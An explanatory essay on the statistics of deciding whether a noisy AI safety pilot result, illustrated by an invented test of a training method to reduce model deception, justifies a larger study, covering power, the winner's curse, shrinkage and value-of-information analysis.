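# When a noisy pilot result should justify scaling up safety research

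## What a pilot study is and what decisions follow from it

A pilot study is a small, cheap test that researchers run before deciding on a larger one. Medicine and the social sciences have long relied on pilots. A team planning a trial with several hundred patients, for example, may first try everything out on sixty. In AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, a pilot usually tests one technique on one small model. The technique might be a new way of training a language model to be honest, or a monitor that checks the model's output for signs of sabotage. Researchers compare the results with a baseline, either the untreated model or a simpler method. Often the technique does slightly better, but on so little data that luck could explain the difference. The researchers then have to decide whether to scale up, which means committing much more money, computing power ("compute")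 or staff time to the technique, or testing it on a much larger model.

### A pilot in numbers

Suppose a team has a training method meant to make a language model less deceptive. The team trains one copy of a small model with the method, keeps an untreated copy as the baseline, and runs 200 independent test conversations with each. A grader marks each conversation as deceptive or honest. The untreated model is deceptive in 40 conversations (20%) and the trained model in 28 (14%). The method appears to have cut deception by 6 percentage points, or nearly a third.

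What the team wants to know is the true effect, the change the method would show if they could measure it without error. What they have is an estimate, and another 200 conversations per model would produce a different one. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, gives the formula for scores that are a plain yes or no: for a rate p over n conversations, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For the difference between two models, one adds the two squared errors and takes the root:

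sqrt(0.2 × 0.8/200 + 0.14 × 0.86/200) ≈ 0.037

So the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points, and the estimate is 6/3.7, or about 1.6, standard errors from zero. Statisticians call this ratio z. It is the observed counterpart of the signal-to-noise ratio, which uses the true effect instead of the estimate and so can't be computed directly.

A z of 1.6 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11. If the method did nothing, and every other assumption behind the calculation held, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 11% of the time. The pilot result is not statistically significant by the usual convention, which requires a p-value of at most 0.05, or a z of at least 1.96 (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025). A p-value of 0.11 does not mean that the method has an 11% chance of being useless, or that it has no effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence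 intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists both among 25 common misreadings, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. The 95% confidence interval is more informative. It runs from 1.3 points worse than the baseline to 13.3 points better, so the data are compatible both with a method that does slight harm and with one that removes two-thirds of the deception.

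Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result, given the true effect. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pilot Studies*, a guide for social scientists who run experiments, gives the rule of thumb that the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors for power to reach 80%. In this pilot, that is 10.5 points, more than half of the deception there was to remove. If the true effect were exactly 6 points, the pilot's power would be about 36%. Even a method that works as well as this one seems to would therefore be more likely than not to produce a non-significant result.

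The standard error measures only the variation due to which conversations were sampled, and it is correct only if the conversations are independent. Miller recomputed the standard error for a reading test in which many questions share one passage, and the correct figure was three times the naive one. If the team's 200 conversations were 20 scenarios with ten rewordings each, and all rewordings of a scenario gave the same result, the team would effectively have 20 observations per model and a standard error of nearly 12 points.

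The formula also leaves out the prior and possible confounders. The prior is the distribution of true effects that the team should have expected before the pilot, ideally based on the record of similar techniques. If most similar techniques shift deception by a point or two, 6 points looks lucky, especially if the team singled out this technique because its result looked good (the winner's curse). A confounder is something besides the technique that changes the measured result. For example, the training may have made the model's answers shorter, and the grader may find less to object to in short answers.

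### Whether it can be run, and whether it works

Many medical researchers would say that the team should never have computed z. The word "pilot" can mean a feasibility pilot, which tests whether the larger study can be run, or an efficacy pilot, which tests whether the treatment works. In *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials*, Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) found that researchers used the term for both. After a survey and a consensus meeting, they settled on the first meaning. They defined a pilot as a small-scale version of all or part of the future study, run to learn whether something can be done, whether to proceed with it, and how. *Bayesian design and analysis of external pilot trials for complex interventions* likewise leaves potential efficacy to a separate phase II trial. For the team with the honesty method, the feasibility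 questions would be whether the training run finishes without badly damaging the model's other abilities, whether the grader agrees with human readers about what counts as deception, and how much each conversation costs.

The strictest version of this view comes from the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), which funds trials of mind and body treatments. NCCIH's *Pilot Studies* says a pilot should answer the question "Can I do this?" against benchmarks set beforehand, such as 70% of participants attending at least 8 of 12 sessions. It says researchers should not run significance tests. Judging whether the treatment works is premature because nobody yet knows how best to deliver it. The samples are also too small to tell a true result from a false positive or a false negative, so NCCIH considers any estimated effect uninterpretable.

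NCCIH also warns against using the pilot's effect to plan the main study. In the invented example, the team would need about 610 conversations per model to have 80% power against a true effect of 6 points. If they run that many and the true effect is 3 points, their power is about 27%, and they will probably conclude that a working method failed. They would have needed about 2,600 conversations per model for 80% power. NCCIH advises starting from the smallest improvement that would change what people do and sizing the study to detect it.

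Its warning about side effects applies equally to AI. A small pilot that shows no harm is weak evidence of safety. If none of the trained model's 200 conversations showed a new and worse failure, the true rate of that failure could still be as high as 1.5%.

*Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials* (Wilson, Hall and colleagues, 2025) accepts that pilots are weak tests of effectiveness but argues for testing it anyway, with a looser cut-off. With 35 patients per arm and the usual strict cut-off, a pilot has 23% power to detect a modest effect. Without any test, however, every treatment goes through. In the paper's example, a cut-off loose enough to pass three-quarters of useless treatments would still stop the other quarter, while losing under 3% of the good ones. For a real diabetes pilot, the best cut-off, calculated from a sceptical prior and assumed costs,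 allowed a false-positive rate of 0.39 instead of the conventional 0.025. The gain over a programme that ignored effectiveness at the pilot stage was worth 66 patients. The gain shrinks as the effect in the pilot becomes a poorer guide to the effect in the main trial, and it vanishes when the correlation between the two falls to about 0.6. That condition matters a good deal when the pilot uses a small model and the main study a large one.

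The invented pilot easily meets the diabetes standard, since any improvement above about 1 point would have been enough. The 0.39 figure depends on that trial's prior and costs, so a safety team would have to work out its own. But Wilson and colleagues have the better case on the principle. An estimate with a large error still shifts the odds, and a team that must choose between techniques anyway has no reason to ignore it. NCCIH is right that nobody should treat the estimate as the true effect.

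People who design efficacy pilots do make that mistake. The trial protocol *Effect of bottled fluoridated water to prevent dental caries in primary teeth* has a sensible rule for stopping. If the pilot had no serious flaws and its estimated benefit is zero or less, there should be no main trial. If the upper 80% confidence limit is below the smallest benefit that would matter for public health, a main trial is probably unjustifiable. Otherwise the main trial goes ahead, with a sample size based on the pilot's own estimate, which NCCIH advises against. For the honesty method, the upper 80% limit is about 9 points, so the first two parts of the rule would stop it only if the smallest improvement that mattered to the team were larger than that.

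### The choices after a pilot

*Consolidated guidance for behavioral intervention pilot and feasibility studies* gives researchers three options (proceed, proceed with changes, do not proceed) and asks them to fix the criteria in advance. *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* adds a caution about hard thresholds, which a good project can miss by chance, and notes a growing preference for red, amber and green zones. For a safety technique it helps to divide the options more finely:

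- Drop the technique and spend the money on another.
- Repeat the pilot at about the same size. Pooled with the first, a second set of 200 conversations per model would bring the standard error down from 3.7 points to 2.6.
- Remove a confounder, for instance by having the grader compare answers of equal length. This may need no more data than the first pilot did.
- Enlarge the study, with many more conversations, several training runs or a bigger model.
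- Adopt the technique in models that people use.

A repeat can also be a better experiment for the same money. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the differences question by question, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. If the two models' scores were correlated at 0.5, this method alone would cut the team's standard error to about 2.7 points, nearly as much as doubling the size of the pilot.

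Adopting is a different kind of decision from the other options. *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis* (Claxton, Neumann and colleagues, 2001), a study of a new drug for Alzheimer's disease, separates two questions that people tend to merge: whether to use the treatment on present evidence, and whether to gather more evidence. For the first, it argues for choosing the option with the higher expected benefit, regardless of statistical significance. Uncertainty matters for the second, because more research is worth paying for only if it could change a decision that might otherwise be wrong.

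Merging the questions leads to mistakes in both directions. A team may leave out a harmless, inexpensive training step because p was 0.11, even though its expected benefit is positive. Or it may add the step and assume no more evidence is needed. Eckermann and Willan's 2007 paper, as summarised by the blog Healthcare Economist, lists three options for a promising treatment: adopt it, adopt it and run a trial, or delay adoption and run a trial. The second suits a method that is inexpensive and easy to remove. The third suits one that slows the model down or might have side effects. In McCardle's older model of technology adoption, as described in *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy*, the decision-maker adopts when the expected benefit is above an upper threshold, rejects when it is below a lower one, and pays for more information in between.

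Adopting a method early can make further research on it harder. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA*, on the assessment of health technology, calls early adoption a "research killer" because people become less willing to collect evidence once a treatment is in routine use. Something similar could easily happen in AI. Once a developer trains every new model with the honesty method, there may be no model without it to use for comparison, unless somebody pays to train one.

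### What scaling up costs

An initial experiment costs far less than a full research project. BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, expects to give its participants $50 to $100 for a first experiment and up to $500 once they have promising preliminary results. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship with about $15,000 of compute a month for each fellow, and Almeida (2026), in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*, puts the stipend at $3,850 a week. Together, the compute and stipend come to about $125,000 per fellow, excluding mentors' time. Grants from the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* can be larger still, and ranged from £50,000 to £1 million in 2025. The institute received more than 800 applications and announced 60 grantees.

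Staff time used to account for most of the cost of a pilot, but AI agents are changing that. Anthropic reported an experiment in April 2026 in which agents did 800 hours of alignment research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. In August it described an agent that tried more than 50 fixes on an early version of a frontier-scale model within 60 hours. Cheaper pilots produce more noisy results to choose among, but they don't make a proper follow-up cheaper. The April experiment used models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The Decoder reported that the next step was a trial on one of Anthropic's production models, where the gain disappeared.

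Compute for that kind of follow-up has to be taken from other uses. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory in which any extra safety compute must come either from customers, who then get less service, or from capabilities research, which postpones more powerful models. Waiting for a large study can also set back safety, because developers keep releasing models without the technique while the study runs. By the time the results arrive, the models may have changed enough that the team has to test the technique again.

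The team with the honesty method therefore has an estimate of 6 points with a standard error of 3.7. It must now decide what to do, given that the next step could cost hundreds of times as much as the first.

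## Why promising pilots overstate the effect, and how to correct for it

The team's estimate of 6 points is probably too high, even if nobody made a mistake. One reason is that people pay attention to results that look good. Another is that techniques with large true effects are rare, so a large estimate would be suspect even if the team had tested only one technique and reported the result regardless. One formula corrects for both, but it requires an estimate of how much the true effects of similar techniques vary, which the pilot doesn't provide.

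### How selection biases a fair estimate

Suppose the honesty method's true effect is 3 points. If the team ran the pilot thousands of times, with fresh conversations each time, the estimates would form a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 3.7. Some estimates would be too high and others too low, but they would be unbiased, meaning that their average would be right.

Now suppose the team follows up only the pilots that pass some test and forgets the others. Any such test cuts off the low end of the curve, so the average of what remains goes up:

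- With no test, the average estimate is 3.0 points.
- Among pilots in which the method beats the baseline at all, it is 4.4 points.
- Among those with an improvement of at least 4 points, it is 6.7.
- Among those with a statistically significant improvement, which here means 7.3 points or more, it is 9.2.

The bias comes entirely from the choice of which pilots to look at, not from a flaw in any one of them. This is the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions. In the statistician Andrew Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a reader recalls that the lowest bidder for a contract has very likely underestimated the cost.

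The honesty method's result was not significant, so it did not pass the strictest of these tests. But if the team would have quietly dropped the method after an estimate of 1 point, then the team applied one of the looser tests.

In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, Van Zwet and Cator (2020) gave the first formal proof that the winner's curse is worst when power is low. They take an unbiased, normally distributed estimate b of a true effect β, with a known standard error se, and keep only the cases where |b|/se exceeds a cut-off c. The average of |b| in those cases is always larger than |β|. The gap widens as the standard error or the cut-off rises, and narrows as the true effect grows. As a proportion of the true effect, the exaggeration depends only on the cut-off and the signal-to-noise ratio |β|/se. For a given cut-off, a higher ratio means more power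 and less exaggeration.

If the true effect is four or five standard errors, nearly every pilot passes the filter. If it is half a standard error, only pilots with a large lucky error pass.

A stricter cut-off therefore makes the winner's curse worse. Van Zwet and Cator warn that the proposal to lower the significance level, meant to make research more reproducible, may backfire for this reason. When power is below 50%, the 95% confidence interval around a significant result contains the true effect less than 95% of the time. In the invented pilot, with a true effect of 3 points, it would do so about 78% of the time.

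The filter is clearly visible in medicine. Van Zwet and Cator converted more than a million published confidence intervals into z-values and found a striking shortage between −2 and 2, where non-significant results would fall.

### Exaggeration and sign errors

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, distinguish two ways in which a significant result can mislead. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. The sign error rate is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction, for example when a method that seems to reduce deception increases it. To calculate either, researchers have to assume a true effect, which Gelman and Carlin insist should come from evidence outside the study. The results for the invented pilot are as follows.

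| True effect (points) | Power | Average significant estimate (points) | Exaggeration ratio | Sign error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8.8 | 8.8 | 22% |
| 3 | 13% | 9.2 | 3.1 | 2% |
| 6 | 36% | 9.9 | 1.6 | below 0.1% |
| 10.5 | 80% | 11.8 | 1.1 | practically zero |

In a pilot of this size, the average significant estimate is around 9 or 10 points whether the method removes 1 point of deception (first row) or 6 (third row). The team can therefore learn very little from a significant result about how well the method works. Gelman and Carlin's rule of thumb is that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and sign errors when it is below 10%.

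Their main example has nearly the same standard error as the invented pilot. Using a survey of 2,972 people, Kanazawa reported in 2007 that 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, against 48% for other parents. The difference of 8 points had a standard error of 3.3 points and a p-value of 0.015. But most known influences on the sex ratio shift it by 2 points or less, and Gelman and Carlin expected any true difference to be well under 1 point. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. At 0.3 points, the overstatement would be 25-fold and the sign would be wrong about 40% of the time.

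The psychologist Daniël Lakens and his co-authors argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (Gelman's names for errors of sign and magnitude) that these two measures don't help researchers design or interpret studies. They prefer simpler tools, such as the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be significant, which is 7.3 points for the invented pilot. A team that doubts any training method could have an effect that large knows before it starts that a significant result would be an overestimate.

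In a reply that Lakens (2025) added to his post *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Gelman says he seldom calculates the two errors for his own work because he rarely selects results by significance, but he still recommends the calculation to people who do. Both sides accept that significant results from small studies are inflated, so the dispute matters little for a safety team. The critical effect size is quicker to calculate, while the table shows how severe the inflation gets.

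### Why an unselected result is also too high

If the team tested one method, once, and had promised to publish any result, there was no selection and so no winner's curse. Even then, an estimate of 6 points is probably too high.

The 6-point estimate could have come from a true effect of 3 points and good luck, or from a true effect of 9 points and equally bad luck. The good and bad luck are equally likely, but if the true effects of such methods are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, an effect of 3 is about 55 times as common as an effect of 9. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, an example of regression to the mean. The philosopher Toby Ord gives another example in a comment on GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a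 lower score on the next, because the population average is 100 and scores of 150 are very rare.

The team knows its pilot estimate but not the true effect, so it must consider the true effects that might lie behind that estimate. Van Zwet and Cator show that the raw estimate is larger than the average of those effects, even though it is right on average across all the data that a fixed true effect might have produced. The excess is a fraction se²/(se² + τ²) of the estimate, where τ (tau) is the standard deviation of true effects around a mean of zero.

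The winner's curse and regression to the mean have different remedies. If every laboratory published every pilot, the winner's curse would disappear from the published record as a whole, but each unusually high estimate would still probably fall if the pilot were repeated. Regression to the mean also works in both directions. A pilot in which the method did 6 points worse than the baseline would probably underestimate the method, so a team that drops a technique after one very bad result makes the same mistake as a team that believes a very good one.

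### The size of the problem in 23,747 medical trials

Records of medical trials are good enough to show how large these errors usually are. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) collected the main result of 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews. The true effect in each trial is unknown, but they could still estimate the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios across trials, because each trial's z-value is its signal-to-noise ratio plus a chance error with a standard deviation of 1. They fitted a curve to all the z-values and removed the part of the spread that chance would produce.

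The median ratio was 0.84, which corresponds to a power of 13%. Average power was 28%, and about 88% of the trials had less than 80% power. Most had been planned to have 80% or 90% power to detect an effect that doctors would care about. Van Zwet and colleagues attribute the shortfall to most treatments doing less good than people had hoped, rather than to poor planning.

If a trial with the median power of 13% reaches significance, it overstates its effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average. The invented pilot has the same power if the true effect is 3 points, which would make its power typical of medical trials. For a trial whose result is only just significant, with a z of 1.96, the typical factor is about 1.7. This factor is lower because trials of treatments that work well reach significance far more often, so a significant result is some evidence that the trial's power was above the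 median. The 1.7 figure is more useful to someone reading a just-significant result, because they don't know the trial's true power.

### Choosing the best of several

A team that tests several techniques and continues with the best one is filtering its results, even if it sets no threshold. James Smith and Robert Winkler named the resulting overestimate the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short by that amount. With 30 options, the expected shortfall is about two standard deviations, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

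In separate pilots with a standard error of 3.7 points, the best of three useless methods would appear to reduce deception by 3.2 points on average. The best of ten would appear to reduce it by 5.8 points, almost the same as the 6 points the team found. The best of 50, about as many fixes as Anthropic's agent tried in 60 hours, would appear to reduce it by 8.4 points. So the team can't interpret its result without knowing how many other methods it tried, including any it abandoned early.

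The curse weakens when some options are better than others, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces figures that a simulation error had made too small. If the true values of the three options are one standard error apart, the chooser finds the best one 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54 standard errors, not the 0.22 originally reported. If they are two standard errors apart, the chooser finds the best one 92% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.21 standard errors.

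*The optimizer's curse* stresses that a method can still be a good choice even when its estimate is inflated. If all the pilots were equally noisy and the team had no other reason to prefer one method, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The inflation does harm when the team compares that estimate with something that isn't inflated, such as the cost of scaling up or the well-measured effect of an older technique.

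### Planning the main study from the pilot

The inflated estimate does the most damage when the team uses it to set the size of the next study, which NCCIH warns against. Overstating the effect by some factor shrinks the planned sample by the square of that factor. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, describe a pilot with an estimated 4-point gain in survival. If the true gain is 1 point, a study planned on that estimate will have a sixteenth of the patients it needs. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, make a similar complaint about political scientists.

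Main studies that are too small are not balanced out by ones that are larger than necessary, because researchers often abandon the larger ones before they start. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, gives the example of a pilot with three groups of 25 people and a true effect that accounts for about 6% of the variation between them. The estimate from such a pilot could easily be 1%. The researchers would then calculate that they needed 957 observations, and many would abandon the project. The projects that continued would be those whose pilots happened to produce higher estimates.

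Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this follow-up bias. In their simulations, main studies planned from small pilots had less power than intended, even without publication bias.

Suppose the true effect of the honesty method is again 3 points, and the team can run at most 1,000 conversations per model in the main study. It will go ahead only if the pilot's estimate is at least 4.8 points, since a lower estimate would call for a bigger study. About a third of pilots will produce an estimate that high, and those estimates will average 7.2 points. To detect an effect of 7.2 points, the team would plan about 410 conversations per model and expect 80% power, but the study's power to detect the true effect of 3 points would be about 20%.

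Lakens describes two ways to plan more cautiously. One is to use a program that corrects for selection on significance, which in one of his examples raised the sample from 17 people per group to 73. The other, known as safeguard power, is to plan for the lower end of a 60% confidence interval. For the invented pilot, the lower end is 2.8 points, so the study would need about 2,900 conversations per model instead of the 610 calculated from the raw estimate. Lakens notes that both methods are more conservative but not necessarily more accurate. Neither uses information about how well techniques like the one in the pilot normally work.

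### Shrinking the estimate

Shrinkage does use that information. If true effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the best estimate of the true effect after the pilot is

adjusted effect = τ²/(τ² + se²) × estimate

and the standard deviation of the uncertainty that remains is the square root of τ²se²/(τ² + se²). If the prior mean is not zero, the formula applies to the distance between the estimate and the mean. The fraction is the weight on the pilot. It is close to 1 when the pilot is precise compared with the spread of true effects, and close to 0 when noise swamps that spread.

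Suppose the team believes that the effects of methods like this average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. About two-thirds of the methods would then change deception by less than 3 points in either direction. The squared standard error is 14, so the weight on the pilot estimate is 9/(9 + 14), or 0.39. The 6-point estimate shrinks to about 2.3 points, with a remaining standard deviation of about 2.3.

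That leaves an 84% chance that the method helps at all, but only a 6% chance that it helps by 6 points or more. If the team repeated the pilot at the same size, it should expect an improvement of about 2.3 points, with a 30% chance that the trained model would do worse than the baseline. A disappointing repeat would therefore be weak evidence that the method had failed.

The team's prior can also be understood as adding about 310 conversations per model in which the method made no difference. Averaging those with the 200 real ones gives an effect of 2.3 points. The website BeerAdvocate, which GiveWell's post uses as an example, makes a similar adjustment. It ranks beers as though each had ten extra reviews with an average score, so that a beer with two perfect reviews can't top the list.

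Everything depends on the prior, however. The same pilot gives these results under different ones:

| Prior mean (points) | Prior standard deviation (points) | Weight on the pilot | Adjusted effect (points) | Chance that the method helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7% | 0.4 | 66% |
| 0 | 2 | 22% | 1.3 | 77% |
| 0 | 3 | 39% | 2.3 | 84% |
| 0 | 5 | 64% | 3.8 | 90% |
| 0 | 10 | 88% | 5.3 | 93% |
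| 2 | 3 | 39% | 3.6 | 94% |

The standard error matters as much as the prior. If the 200 conversations were really 20 scenarios, each worded ten ways, and the true standard error were nearly 12 points, the prior in the third row would shrink the estimate to 0.4 points.

Shrinkage can also change which technique ranks first. Suppose a rival method has an estimate of 4 points with a standard error of 1.5. The honesty method's raw estimate is higher, at 6 points. But with a prior standard deviation of 3, the rival's estimate shrinks only to 3.2, and the rival ranks first.

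A team that shrinks its estimate toward a prior should not correct again for the winner's curse. Van Zwet and Cator prove that when the prior is right, the bias in the size of the shrunken estimate disappears as the selection gets stricter, whereas the bias in the raw estimate gets worse. The prior already reflects how rare large effects are, and selecting a result doesn't change that. But the prior has to describe all the techniques that people tried. If the team bases it on published successes, it will overstate how common large effects are, and the shrunken estimate will still tend to be too large.

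### Whether an invented prior is better than none

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the prior for a new safety technique. Charity evaluators had this argument years ago. Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, which recommends charities on the evidence for their work, was objecting to people who took rough estimates of a charity's impact at face value. He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Almost anyone would trust the second rating more, yet a ranking by raw averages puts the first restaurant on top. (Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him.)

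Karnofsky rejected the common claim that having no strong prior justifies taking an estimate literally, because everyone knows something about how much actions of a given kind usually achieve. He also rejected the common practice of cutting estimates by some round fraction to be safe, because the right discount depends on how noisy the estimate is and how strong the prior is. Halving every promising pilot result, for instance, is correct only if the standard error equals the spread of true effects around zero.

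He also conceded that a prior needs a reference class, a set of similar cases, and that people can argue endlessly about which cases are similar. He thought formal calculations of this kind were rarely reasonable in practice, and preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it.

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a Coverage Critic post by a former GiveWell analyst, argues against this position. A "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term, replaces a hard problem with an apparently simple one that requires something nobody has. The analyst accepted that shrinkage may be an excellent solution for organisations with plenty of data on their past estimates and what they later achieved. Most funders of new causes have no such data, and making up a prior only makes their ignorance look like mathematics. The analyst wrote that "a state of ignorance is not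 a probability distribution." The post recommends using several models, testing them where feedback is available, and learning more about the subject.

Part of this criticism is right. In the table above, raising the prior's standard deviation from 1 point to 5 multiplies the adjusted effect by nearly ten. David Barry, a reader of GiveWell's post, found something similar for charities that treat a parasitic disease. He assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved came from the top 5% of the range. If the middle 95% of such charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the expected cost before seeing the estimate was about $4,500 per life, but if they differed by a factor of 10, it was $260. A team that reports an adjusted effect of "2.3 points" without explaining why it chose a prior standard deviation of 3 points is claiming more than it knows.

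But taking the 6 points literally also assumes a prior, one with unlimited spread. Even a standard deviation of 10 would mean that about a third of all such methods change deception by more than 10 points, in a model that is deceptive only 20% of the time. No one who has worked on training methods believes that. We can't tell from the data whether the right figure is 1.3 or 3.8, but every prior in the table puts it below 6, and an estimate of 6 or more would require a prior mean at least that high. Karnofsky is therefore right on the main point, and the critics' point is a reason to show a range of priors instead of one.

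A team can also work out which prior would change its decision. If it would continue for any expected effect of at least 1 point, the honesty method passes unless the prior, centred on zero, has a standard deviation below about 1.7. People who can't agree on an exact standard deviation may well agree on whether it is above 1.7.

One way to make the prior less of an invention is to borrow it from a field with better records. *Empirical prior distributions for Bayesian meta-analyses of binary and time to event outcomes* (Bartoš, Otte and colleagues, 2023) derives priors for medicine as a whole and for its branches from close to half a million trial outcomes. With the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios that van Zwet and colleagues found in the Cochrane trials, the estimate from the invented pilot, which had a z of 1.6, would shrink to about 60% of its original size, or 3.6 points. That is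 probably generous, since many of those trials were much larger than a pilot. Van Zwet and colleagues expect some statisticians to object to treating a new trial as interchangeable with thousands of old ones, and they offer the method as an addition to other analyses.

Gelman and colleagues suggest a procedure for cases with no clean record. Researchers first estimate a plausible effect for when the treatment works as intended. They halve it because effects in practice will range from zero to that figure, then halve it again on the assumption that half the people will not respond at all. If the honesty method would remove 8 points of deception when the training worked, the first guess for its average effect would be 2 points. With that as the prior mean and the same standard deviation of 3, the adjusted effect is 3.6 points. Dividing by four is crude, but the team has to state what it expects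 and why, so critics can dispute specific assumptions.

The best source for the spread of true effects is the team's own archive. Suppose it has run 50 pilots like this one on different methods, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Chance error alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.7. Standard deviations combine as squares, so the spread of true effects is the square root of 4.8² − 3.7², or about 3 points. Van Zwet and colleagues did the same subtraction on the Cochrane trials, and it doesn't require knowing any method's true effect. Fifty pilots would estimate the spread only to within a range of about 2 to 3.7 points, which puts the honesty method's adjusted effect between 1.4 and 3.0 points, a much narrower range than the table's.

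The archive has to include the failures. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) deals with the harder case in which some results are left out. The team can check the prior by rerunning a sample of its old pilots and plotting the new estimates against the old ones. The slope of the fitted line estimates the weight τ²/(τ² + se²). A slope near 0.4 would support the prior used here, and a slope near zero would mean that the pilots had measured almost nothing but noise. The calculation assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. If a few techniques work far better than the rest, very large estimates should be shrunk less than the formula shrinks them.

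## When a larger study is worth its cost

After shrinkage, the honesty method's expected effect is 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Whether a larger study is worth its cost depends on what the team would do with the result. If the team would make the same decision about using the method whatever the study found, the study has no value to it. This idea underlies value-of-information analysis, a branch of decision theory that health economists use to judge which trials deserve funding.

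### What is at stake in the decision

Suppose each percentage point of deception removed is worth $1 million to the developer over the life of the model, and using the method costs $3 million, mostly because it slows the model. Adopting the method then pays only if the true effect is above 3 points. The expected effect is 2.3 points (2.35 before rounding), so adopting it would lose about $650,000 on average. On present evidence, the team should leave the method out.

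Not adopting could be the wrong choice. If the true effect is 5 points, the team gives up $2 million. If the true effect is 1 point, the team is already right, and a study confirming that wouldn't change its decision. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) call the gain from switching to the better choice the "opportunity benefit", which is zero whenever new information doesn't change the decision.

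The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average of this gain over all the true effects that the team considers possible. *Beyond expected values* (2023), a paper on environmental decisions, defines it as the expected value under certainty minus the expected value under uncertainty. For a choice between adopting and not adopting:

EVPI = E[max(value of adopting, value of not adopting)] − max(E[value of adopting], E[value of not adopting])

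E stands for the average. In the first term, the team learns the true effect before choosing, while in the second it has to choose without knowing it. The second term is zero here because not adopting is worth zero and adopting is worth less than that on average. For the first term, the true effect has a 39% chance of being above 3 points, and when it is, it exceeds 3 by an average of 1.65 points. The EVPI is therefore 0.39 × $1.65 million, or about $640,000.

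If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a short formula gives the same result:

EVPI = v × [s × φ(d/s) − d × Φ(−d/s)]

Here v is the value of a point ($1 million), s is the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty (2.34 points), and d is the distance between the expected effect and the break-even effect (0.65 points). φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given value, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that value. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace the integral behind this formula to Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s. They warn that it can mislead when the uncertainty isn't normal. Jackson and colleagues describe a simulation that works for any distribution. It draws a possible true effect at random, records how much better the best choice would have been than the current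 one, and averages the results over many draws.

The EVPI is an upper limit. No study of the honesty method, however large, could be worth more than $640,000 to this team.

### What a study of a given size is worth

Real studies leave some uncertainty behind. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a particular study, before subtracting its cost:

EVSI = E[value of the best choice after seeing the study's result] − value of the best choice now

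Suppose the follow-up has 2,000 conversations per model, ten times as many as the pilot, which would give a standard error of about 1.2 points. To find the EVSI, the team needs to estimate how far the follow-up is likely to move its expected effect. *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size* simplifies this by expressing current knowledge as a number of hypothetical participants. The team's prior was equivalent to about 310 conversations per model, and the pilot added 200, for a total of about 510. Another 2,000 would resolve 2,000/2,510 of the current variance, or about 80%. The EVPI formula then gives the EVSI if s is multiplied by the square root of that fraction, which reduces s from 2.34 to 2.09.

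The follow-up would change the team's mind if it showed a reduction of at least 3.2 points (slightly more than 3, because the earlier evidence pulls the combined estimate down). There is a 38% chance of that, and in those cases adopting would gain $1.45 million on average, so the expected value of the follow-up is about $550,000.

Subtracting the cost of the study gives the expected net benefit of sampling. The table uses an assumed cost of $20 for each additional pair of conversations, one with each model, including grading. It leaves out fixed costs.

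| Conversations per model | EVSI | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $235,000 | $4,000 | $231,000 |
| 1,000 | $477,000 | $20,000 | $457,000 |
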